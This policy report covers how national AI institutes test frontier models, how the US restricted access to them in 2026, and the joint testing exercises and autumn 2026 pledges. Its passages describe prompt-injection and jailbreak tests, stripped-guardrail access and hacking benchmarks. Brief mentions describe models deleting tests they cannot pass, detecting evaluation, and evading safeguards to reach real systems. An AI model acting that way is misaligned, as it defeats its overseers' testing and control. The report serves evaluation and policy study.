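| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, safeguards against biological misuse | UK AISI | More than a dozen reports | Not given |
| Anthropic's classifiers | CAISI and UK AISI | Five examples, no total | Not given |

Nearly all of these details come from the companies whose products had the flaws. The institutes published only short notices that refer readers to the companies' accounts: NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The reported findings are credible because a company has little reason to invent a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' sessions. But the companies chose which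 findings to describe, and readers can't tell from their accounts how many weaknesses remained.

### How an institute gets access to a model

The institutes could test in such depth because the companies gave them far more access than a customer gets. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have locked the testers out. Anthropic provided models at every level of protection from none to full, along with design documents and live scores from its classifiers. The scores let testers see at once whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to success.

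This kind of access also saves time, because a tester who can see how a filter works doesn't have to spend weeks guessing and can find flaws that would take a real attacker much longer to discover. Developers get expert testers with a background in national security, and UK AISI can pursue its aims of helping governments understand the risks and helping developers improve their security.

CAISI has widened its access to models through agreements with developers. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its partners, and a spokesperson said updated memoranda were in place with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers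 often supplied versions without guardrails.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. This worked well for almost three years, and they credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. A company that values the tests will usually keep cooperating, whereas a legal duty might lead it to hand over the minimum and keep its engineers out of the meetings. But a voluntary system is weak when the company, or someone with power over it, would rather not share.

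### Models restricted for their hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. It limited access to about 200 organisations, including the US government, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Foreign governments then learned how much their access depended on the company.

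Anthropic went to American agencies first. It briefed CISA and the Commerce Department before announcing Mythos Preview, and the NSA received access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. UK AISI also tested the model and found that it was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This was apparently the same exercise that the institutes later used on Kimi K3. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had already acted on its findings. Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic but couldn't test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

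Germany is a rich country and a close ally of the United States, so politics alone can't explain the difference. UK AISI had worked with Anthropic for well over a year and had repeatedly found flaws the company wanted to know about. In April, at least, that record seems to have mattered more than the size of a country's economy.

From June the US government took a much larger part in the decisions. It issued a directive under its export control rules, which normally govern the sale of sensitive technology abroad, ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had switched both off for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. Presumably it had no quick way to check its users' nationality. Some organisations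 that already had Mythos Preview were able to keep it.

Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July CNBC reported that the companies would need approval for their partner lists for such models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. But the administration had just cut off access to two of Anthropic's models for weeks, so companies had good reason to take its requests seriously.

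On 1 September, a month after the White House presented a voluntary cyber security review for frontier models, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did have access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that, at about the same time, OpenAI had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The decision might therefore have been Anthropic's alone.

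On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names the models released that week as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), American officials said they wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the models went to partners. This has some logic, because a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software could reveal weaknesses in American networks, which the government would want to repair before anyone else learned of them. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so delaying British tests also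 delays warning British defenders about flaws that attackers might find independently.

One official also told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". But UK AISI had tested both Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra at an early stage, which is consistent with that policy only if American testers had finished with those models first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had lifted the restriction and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal allows the companies to share models but doesn't require it. Neither the 2024 memorandum nor the 2025 deal contains a published promise that the United States will let British testers see American models, so the White House broke no agreement when it asked the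 companies to wait.

The EU got less access, and got it later. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then Mythos 5.1 was already in use, but ENISA had no access to it.

### What a government without a leading developer gains

Most governments that want to test frontier models, including those of Canada and South Korea, have no leading AI company of their own. The UK is in roughly the same position, since Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Pairing with another government helps such governments in several ways, but it doesn't guarantee them access to the next model.

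Methods and people are the easiest things to share. Good tests are slow and expensive to develop, so an institute that borrows them from a partner can start years ahead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up bodies like UK AISI, often with British help, and that safety organisations around the world use UK AISI's testing tools. An institute with these tools can test open-weight models on its own.

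Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed the 32-step attack about three months after Mythos Preview, though less reliably. A government that can't access the best American models could therefore study a weaker version of the same abilities after a short delay. This is useful for research and planning, but much less useful as a warning, because attackers can download the model on the same day as the testers.

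A partner can also share its findings. For a small institute that couldn't run a deep test itself, these may be more useful than access to the model. Canada can now receive sensitive British reports through Five Eyes channels, but Japan has no comparable clause in its technology deal with the United States. In every case, the developer's contract may determine what the partner can share.

Some governments make agreements directly with developers. In June 2026, South Korea's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI to exchange knowledge about evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk uses of AI, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). This can help Korea write tests for its own language and industries, with which an American developer may have little experience. It also gives OpenAI's engineers a reason to respond to the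 institute. But an agreement with an American company does not protect Korea against requests the American government makes of that company.

Observers drew different conclusions from the British case. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more refusals because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, saw the case as a loss for safety in general because he considers UK AISI more capable overall than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory.

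Brundage's point explains why the UK has some bargaining power. If British testers find flaws that American ones miss, American companies and their customers lose by shutting the British testers out. The October reversal fits this explanation, although ordinary diplomacy could also have produced it. Mandatory testing would give the UK a firmer claim, but only over companies that want to sell in Britain. A developer could respond by releasing its most sensitive models only to American partners, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1.

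The UK and Canada renewed their partnership two days after the report of the American reversal. They can divide the work, compare methods and warn each other, but neither can protect the other from losing access to models, because both depend on the same few American companies. A single request from the White House could stop those companies from sharing with either country.

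## How do national institutes test the same AI system together?

Institutes that can't get early access to the newest American models can still test open-weight ones and compare their methods. Nine countries and the European Union do this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members have run three joint exercises in which several institutes tested the same models. The scores are out of date, but the exercises showed how much a score can change when a different team runs the same test.

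### A network without powers

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They wanted to build an international network to advance the science of AI safety. The statement commits them to very little. It lists steps that cooperation "may include", such as creating tests together and sharing information about models "as appropriate".

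The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The same ten are still members. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but have no seats of their own, while Kenya joined without having signed.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, described its members as "technical organisations" in its mission statement. The Network publishes test results and advice, and each member decides what to do with them under its own laws. It can't license models, block their release or make developers hand them over.

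Before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended that the members agree on standards, particularly for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The members have instead concentrated on measurement, which is easier to agree on because a government can improve its tests without deciding what any company should have to do.

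The Network took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became its coordinator for 2026. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. CAISI remains a member and hosted the San Diego meeting, but NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI also wants to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and counter "authoritarian influence".

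| Exercise | Institutes in the lead | Subject of the tests | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | School maths, reading comprehension and knowledge in 14 languages | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Singapore | Safeguards in ten languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 |
| Agent exercise, July 2025 | Singapore and the UK | Data leaks and fraud in nine languages; hacking tasks | Four unnamed models, plus two as judges |

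### Why two institutes can report different risks

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. The institutes knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models from very good ones, but they wanted to study the testing process.

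On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model answered 96.4% correctly in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The institutes exchanged code and logs to find out why. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed the model different lengths for its reasoning. Once the teams aligned their methods, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%, although the model had not changed.

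The institutes' results differed even more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, but this time nobody had made a mistake. The American testers had the model reason before answering, spent extra time improving their instructions, and got a score of 82.7. The British testers gave only basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore's testers added four worked examples to basic instructions and got 77.5. The American score is probably closest to what the model can do for a skilled user, and the British one to what it does for someone who simply types in a question. Both are useful, but a government that compares them without knowing how the testers worked could easily think they came from different models.

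The same thing can happen in a security test. Suppose two institutes ask a model to write an exploit. One cuts off long answers and records a failure, while the other lets the model finish and records a success. The first institute would then understate the model's danger to its government. Even without such an error, the institute that put more work into its instructions to the model would normally report a higher risk. Results also depend on the model's version and on the company that hosts it, because some hosts run compressed copies that perform worse than the original.

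Language is another reason results differ. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, compared with 73.7% for the other. Results were usually a little worse in other languages than in English, and jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. But on privacy, results were worse in English than in other languages. An institute that tested only in English would therefore have overestimated some safeguards and underestimated others.

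The right answer can also depend on a country's law. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone violate copyright, using T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A model that helped the user would have failed the test as designed, even though the request was legal in Canada.

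### Data leaks and fraud in nine languages

The members published the results of the agent exercise on 17 July 2025, when they met in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). The full account, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists participants from every member except the United States. The American institute contributed indirectly, because the hacking tests used its version of one benchmark. The exercise aimed to develop better, shared ways of testing agents, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

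Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud. The testers collected tasks from public benchmarks. Some had been written for chatbots, so the testers rewrote questions such as "how can I do this" as instructions to do it. Kenya added ten new fraud tasks. The testers then wrote simulated tools for the agent, so that it could appear to search a website or send money without affecting anyone. The final set had 156 tasks and 132 tools in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

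Two models acted as agents. Model A was a larger model with closed weights and Model B a smaller one with open weights. At each step the agent reasoned about the task, then used a tool or gave the user its final answer. The tasks put it in one of three situations:

| Situation | Tasks per language | Example | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user | 93 | Retrieve someone else's chat history | The agent refuses outright |
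| An ordinary user and a hidden hostile instruction | 38 | Read a file that tells the agent to send private data to a stranger | The agent does the user's task without obeying the hidden instruction |
| An ordinary user with an unclear or risky request | 25 | Post tweets from a file in which one tweet contains a password | The agent avoids the harm, or asks the user what to do |

A malicious user tests the safeguards, while a hidden instruction is the prompt injection from our email example. The last situation involves no attacker. An agent that sends a bank statement to the wrong person because two contacts have the same name causes harm, but neither a jailbreak test nor a prompt injection test would reveal the problem.

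Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages (range 33% to 57%), and Model B passed about 23% (range 14% to 35%). All these rates were lower than the rate for jailbreaking, the weakest category in the multilingual exercise. The comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks, but it suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

Model A did not necessarily cause harm in the 54% of tasks it failed on average, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate a tool. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The average also depends on the mix of situations. In Kiswahili, Model A passed 33% of the tasks with a malicious user, 79% of those with a hidden instruction and 72% of those with an unclear request. Its overall rate was 51% because most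 of the tasks had a malicious user. If each situation had counted equally, the rate would have been 61%. The French team concluded that testers should report the situations separately, which is clearly better for anyone deciding whether to use an agent.

A model can also look safe because it performs poorly. Model B passed more tasks with ordinary users in Farsi than in English, even when there was a hidden hostile instruction. The Canadian team, which studied the Farsi results, thinks the model was worse at following instructions in Farsi, including the attacker's. If so, the model's next version could be more useful to Farsi speakers but also easier to attack. In other cases, an agent copied a hidden instruction from a web page as if it were ordinary text, and the testers took this as a sign that they needed more realistic attacks.

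Results were slightly better in English than in the other languages overall, but only for Model A. The Korean team compared 239 pairs of results for the same task in English and Korean. Of the 112 that passed in English, 50 failed in Korean. Only nine failed in English but passed in Korean. This is strong evidence that a pass in English is not enough for Korean users, at least with these two models.

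### People and models as judges

Reading each record of an agent's actions and deciding whether the agent passed is slow, so testers often use another language model, called a judge model, to do it. In the agent exercise, two judge models assessed every record. Human reviewers in the participating countries then assessed the same records, using a main sheet that did not show the judge models' verdicts.

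UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one judge disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% of the time on average, and the other about 28%. The rates for individual languages ranged from 15% to 41%. In the multilingual exercise, where the judge only had to read a chatbot's answer, the highest disagreement rate was 18.9%, for Japanese.

The judge models were usually more lenient than people. In the multilingual exercise, a judge model often accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In one case, a user wanted to DNA-test a lock of a named person's hair. The tested model suggested consulting a lawyer but also explained which hair would work and how to store it. The judge model accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because of the detail. In tests of agents, some judge models passed a model that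 had started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. Human reviewers failed it because it had already done part of the harm.

But testers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, since the judge models were sometimes too strict. The Japanese team looked at 25 English tasks in which a hidden instruction was meant to make the agent leak data. Its reviewers passed one agent in 84% of these tasks, but a judge model passed the same agent in only 28%. From the same records, one institute could have reported that the agent resisted most attacks and another that it failed to resist most of them.

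Human reviewers also make mistakes, and some cases are hard for anyone to judge. For example, the reviewers disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on how to judge such cases before the test. They also advise caution about small differences, because each result came from a single run and a gap of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

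### Hacking tasks

UK AISI led the other part of the agent exercise, a capability test that measured how well two open-weight models, Model E and Model F, could hack. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the models, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

They used two sets of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the solver has to break through some protection to find a hidden string of text. Cybench has 40 tasks of professional difficulty, and Intercode has 79 that are mostly easier. The agent could type commands and run programs. In the standard set-up, it had ten separate attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

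The choice of benchmark affected success rates far more than anything else. In one set of runs, Seah and colleagues measured average success rates of 10.5% for Model E and 8.2% for Model F on Cybench, compared with 67.5% and 56.5% on Intercode. A government that had seen results from only one benchmark would have thought the models either quite skilled or nearly harmless, depending on which benchmark it was.

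The testers then changed one setting at a time, starting with the **token budget**. Doubling it to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E had used up its budget in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench. The records show that Model E often repeated the same plan after it had failed, and in 29% of attempts it gave the same command at least three times in a row. Model F more often gave up early. A larger budget could help a stronger model that uses it well, so testers need to check each time where the benefit ends.

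**Temperature** is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. One model did worse when the testers raised it above 0.85, while the other hardly changed. The sensitive model is Model E in the detailed results but Model F in the summary of the exercise. The detailed results are probably right, because they include an explanation for the difference. Model F's other settings ruled out very unlikely words, and Model E's did not. At the highest temperature, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions as at the lowest, but its average score on Intercode was 39% lower.

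Changing the agent's **tools** had little effect on its success. When the testers removed its tool for running Python programs, it usually ran them from the command line instead, and when they removed the command line, it used Python to give the commands. Removing one tool may therefore not stop an agent from doing what the tool was for, though these workarounds used more tokens. On Intercode, removing the Python tool increased token use many times over.

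**Prompts** that told the agent to reason more carefully did not help either. On Intercode, Model E's success rate fell from 67.5% to about 62%, and Model F's from 56.5% to 50.8% with one of the new prompts. The testers' statistical analysis of all the variations together found no significant effect of prompts. In the pilot, by contrast, the team that put the most work into its instructions got the highest score on the reading test. Testers therefore have to try several prompts, because they can't assume that a longer or more careful one brings out a model's full ability.

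Some failures came from faults in the test setup rather than from the models. The instructions for one Intercode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this error caused four of ten attempts to fail. Other tasks required a download from the internet, which the test computer couldn't reach. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Many of these tasks could still be solved another way, but in a capability test such faults can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

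### One attempt or ten

The average success rate is the chance that a single attempt works. An attacker may need only one success, so testers also measure pass@*k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

The two measures can differ widely. For example, a model might succeed in 10% of attempts, roughly the result on Cybench. If every attempt at every task has an independent 10% chance of success, the formula used for repeated email attacks gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about a 65% chance of solving a given task at least once in ten attempts. The chance is 41% with five attempts and 88% with 20. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, the model would solve about 26 at least once in ten rounds, but only four in an average round.

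An average of 10% could also come from a model that always solves the same four tasks and never the other 36. That model would still have solved only four tasks after ten rounds. Readers can't tell from the average which of the two models was tested, so testers need to publish the results for each task.

The Intercode results fell between these extremes. Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did the same on 45. An institute that made only one attempt could therefore have recorded either a success or a failure by luck on about half of the tasks. Ten attempts were more than the testers needed for a stable average, since the first five removed most of the uncertainty that repetition could remove.

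Which measure is better depends on the attack. An attacker looking for a flaw in a downloaded program can try a thousand times in private, so pass@*k* better reflects the danger. An attacker already inside a company's network may set off an alarm with the first mistake, so the average for a single attempt is more informative. Two institutes could correctly report 65% and 10% for the same model if the first used pass@10 and the second used the average.

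All four models in the agent exercise are now old, so their scores are of little use for judging current ones. When UK AISI and CAISI tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a whole company network. The exercise's advice on method is still useful. It was to try several settings on a few tasks first, raise the token budget until doing so stops helping, and make sure that every task can be solved with the equipment provided.

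### What the members agree on

The members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss what they had learned. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the eight points of agreement they published in February 2026, several of which address problems in the joint exercises. The members agreed that testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, give the uncertainty of each result and check the records for faults. Testers should also choose settings that suit their purpose, whether they want to measure a model's best performance or its usual performance. They should consider different languages and cultures, report each test separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

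Few testers would object to any of this. The five questions that the members left open are harder:

- Should every test start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm?
- What should testers with little money or time do first?
- How much should they publish, if the details could help an attacker?
- How much freedom should a standard report template allow?
- How should they test a complete product rather than just the model inside it?

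The last question matters a great deal for products such as the email assistant, whose safety depends partly on its permissions.

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul and completed their first joint guide to testing, *Best Practice*. It is for outside testers who use existing benchmarks and have a program or a judge model score the answers. Under the guide, testers who compare models should always score the answers the same way, which would have prevented the pilot's gap on the maths problems. They may use different prompts for different models to see each one at its best, but they have to record what they tried and why. Such a record would at least have explained the pilot's gap on the reading test.

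The guide is most specific about how to avoid inflated scores. If testers improve their prompts on the same tasks they later report, the prompts may work only on those tasks. The members suggest setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, using 70–80% of the tasks to improve the set-up, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. This split is sensible for large benchmarks, but it would leave only eight to twelve of Cybench's 40 tasks for the final score, so a single task could change the result by 8 to 13 percentage points. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and add that the absolute number of tasks matters more.

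The members also want testers to compare a judge model's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, keep complete logs, and state whether the tested model's safeguards were on. Models sometimes find the answers online or delete the part of a test that they can't pass, so the members recommend cutting off internet access unless a task needs it. But in the hacking exercise, many of the hardest tasks failed because they had no internet connection. Testers should also report any sign that a model has detected that it is being tested.

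The guide's main weakness for security testing is that it excludes red teaming, tests of safeguards and tests of agents. The members note that much of their advice also applies to agents, and they refer readers to other publications for the rest. But the guide contains no agreed method for the tests that matter most to the user of an email assistant. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

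UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes answers that three members have since proposed to some of the open questions. Singapore's institute explains how to test a complete product in a realistic environment. The French institute advises testers with few resources to ask first which decision the test should inform and what result would change it. It then recommends starting with a quick test and going deeper only if that test finds something. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold hacking tasks and successful jailbreaks, because attackers could use them and models could learn the answers in training.

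Canada's exception is reasonable, but it covers much of the material that another institute would need to repeat a security test. The members could exchange this material privately, as the three institutes in the pilot did with their code and logs, but outside researchers would then have to trust the members. The members plan to work on guidance for testing agents next. The July 2025 exercise appears to be the last joint test they have published. Unless they run another, the new guidance will have to draw on experience with much weaker agents.

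## What did governments and companies promise in autumn 2026?

The institutes in the Network can agree on how to measure a model, but they can't make a developer hand one over. On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, asking companies for mandatory testing before release. On 9 November, France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. This time OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies signed as well.

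By signing, the companies turned some of the September requests into promises. But the wording on testing had become much softer, and the leaders' proposal for an international institution was gone.

### Earlier promises in Seoul and Evian

Sixteen developers had promised more in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. They agreed to assess their models' risks before release, to have people inside and outside the company test the models by attacking them, and to protect unreleased weights against thieves and disloyal staff. Each company also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The companies had to publish their plans by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

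Each company set its own thresholds, so two companies could sign the same commitment and stop at very different points. Still, the commitments had a deadline and a condition for stopping. They also had a wider range of signatories than the Paris Call, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), whose GLM-5.2 model CAISI later tested.

The other starting point was the summit of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, in Evian, France, on 15–17 June 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral joined the leaders for a working lunch. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) argues that the American order against two of Anthropic's models a few days before the summit had made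 the other members' dependence on the United States a leading topic of discussion.

The leaders put little of this in writing. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) is mostly about trade and energy and has one paragraph on frontier models. The leaders asked the G7 cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate", and encouraged cyber security agencies to talk to existing G7 groups. The expert group covers the security of the financial system, so the request should help banks first. According to Bitter, the leaders also agreed on "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models.

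At the close of the summit, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, described a larger plan for a platform on which democracies would set common standards for AI and share what they learned about cybersecurity threats (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). Ministers were to finish the work at a meeting in September. The Paris Call, which includes a common evaluation framework and alerts, overlaps with much of this plan.

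### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, were the first to act. They launched their appeal during the week of the UN General Assembly (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), and its full text is available as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders explained that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. A test for jailbreaks or prompt injection could miss this danger, because it comes from what a system does during its own work, perhaps without any human attacker.

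The text contains three numbered demands. The table separates the parts that concern testing and security.

| Who should act | What they should do | Qualifier | Deadline, threshold or body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory pre-deployment testing | None | None |
| Companies | Have their models independently evaluated | Evaluators must be "qualified" and have "sufficient access" | None |
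| Governments and regional organisations | Develop and coordinate common standards | None | None |
| Governments and regional organisations | Share reports of safety incidents | Only "serious" incidents | None |
| Governments and regional organisations | Give countries in all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation | None | None |
| UN member states | Create an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states | Only "explore" creating it | The institution itself; states would meet when models cross capability thresholds, which the leaders don't define |

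The leaders call for "mandatory" testing, but it's unclear who would impose the duty. They list the testing among the protocols that companies should develop, so a company could arguably meet the demand by ordering its own staff to test every model, without any new law. A legal duty would fit more naturally in the leaders' second demand, which is for governments, but that demand covers standards, transparency and access to expertise, and includes nothing about legislation.

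The requirement for "sufficient access" is useful because an evaluator with only an ordinary customer account can truthfully report that an attack failed even though a better-informed attacker would succeed. CAISI and UK AISI had deeper access than that in 2025.

The proposed institution is the most ambitious and most tentative part of the Call. If states had agreed to meet as soon as any model completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, Claude Mythos Preview would have triggered a meeting in April 2026, about three months before anyone could download a model with a similar ability. But states would first have had to agree on the threshold and on who ran the test, and the leaders left both open.

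In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, to leaders' appeals at the UN that week. He welcomed them but wanted practical solutions because the situation was urgent. His response applies to the Call for Control, which identifies the right tasks but sets no deadlines for them.

### The Paris Call, clause by clause

Macron's meeting, held on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, had about 50 participants. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States didn't sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

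The text has three strands: a common framework for evaluating models, responsibility for everyone in the industry, and the sharing of information about incidents. Who makes the promise varies from clause to clause. In the version that the Dutch government published, the main clauses on testing and security are these:

| Who promises | What they will do | Qualifier | Deadline, threshold or body in charge |
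|---|---|---|---|
| Policy makers, researchers and developers | Set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse for cyber attacks | "Building on existing frameworks" | None |
| All signatories | Strengthen technical cooperation and make test results easier to compare | They "recognize the role" that existing networks "can play" | They mention the Network but give it no task |
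| All signatories | Publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings | None; nobody is named to run the repository |
| All signatories | Ensure strict compliance with safety standards, with independent evaluation | Only standards that national authorities have set or recognised | National authorities oversee compliance |
| Developers | Disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | None | None |
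| Developers | Support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | None |
| Developers | Build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" | None; no condition for using the mechanisms |
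| Developers | Address the removal of safeguards from models | They "acknowledge" the risk | None |
| Developers | Carry out internal red teaming and monitor new capabilities in real time | They "recognize the importance" of rules for this | "Independent oversight" by an unnamed body |
| Policy makers, researchers and developers | Share timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents, and deploy rapid alert systems | They "recognize the value" of better reporting and will explore whether a new mechanism would help | Existing incident-response arrangements |
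| Policy makers | Offer confidential channels to whistleblowers | Concerns must be about "systemic risks" and on "reasonable grounds" | None |

The agreement to **publish findings** is one of the best parts, since none of the four main agreements between pairs of governments requires publication. A standard format would also make it easier to see when two institutes' scores differ only because of their methods. But the signatories don't say who decides which findings are too sensitive to publish. For security tests, this exception could cover every successful jailbreak and working exploit.

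The clause on **strict compliance** has the strongest wording, but its effect is uncertain. It adds nothing where a safety standard is already law or where no authority has set or recognised one, so it matters most for voluntary standards. Read literally, it would commit the companies to follow technical standards that a national authority merely recognises. However, the signatories don't list any such standards, and the United States, home to Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, prefers light regulation. Its executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release and expressly rules out a licensing requirement, as Tanner and colleagues explain.

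The promise of **shutdown mechanisms**, by contrast, is not qualified by "where appropriate". Companies can already do part of what it describes, as Anthropic showed in June when it switched off two released models for every customer. The newer part covers training and internal use, when a model may be running inside a company before any outsider has tested it. The developers don't say what would make them use the mechanism, so a company could build and maintain one without ever using it.

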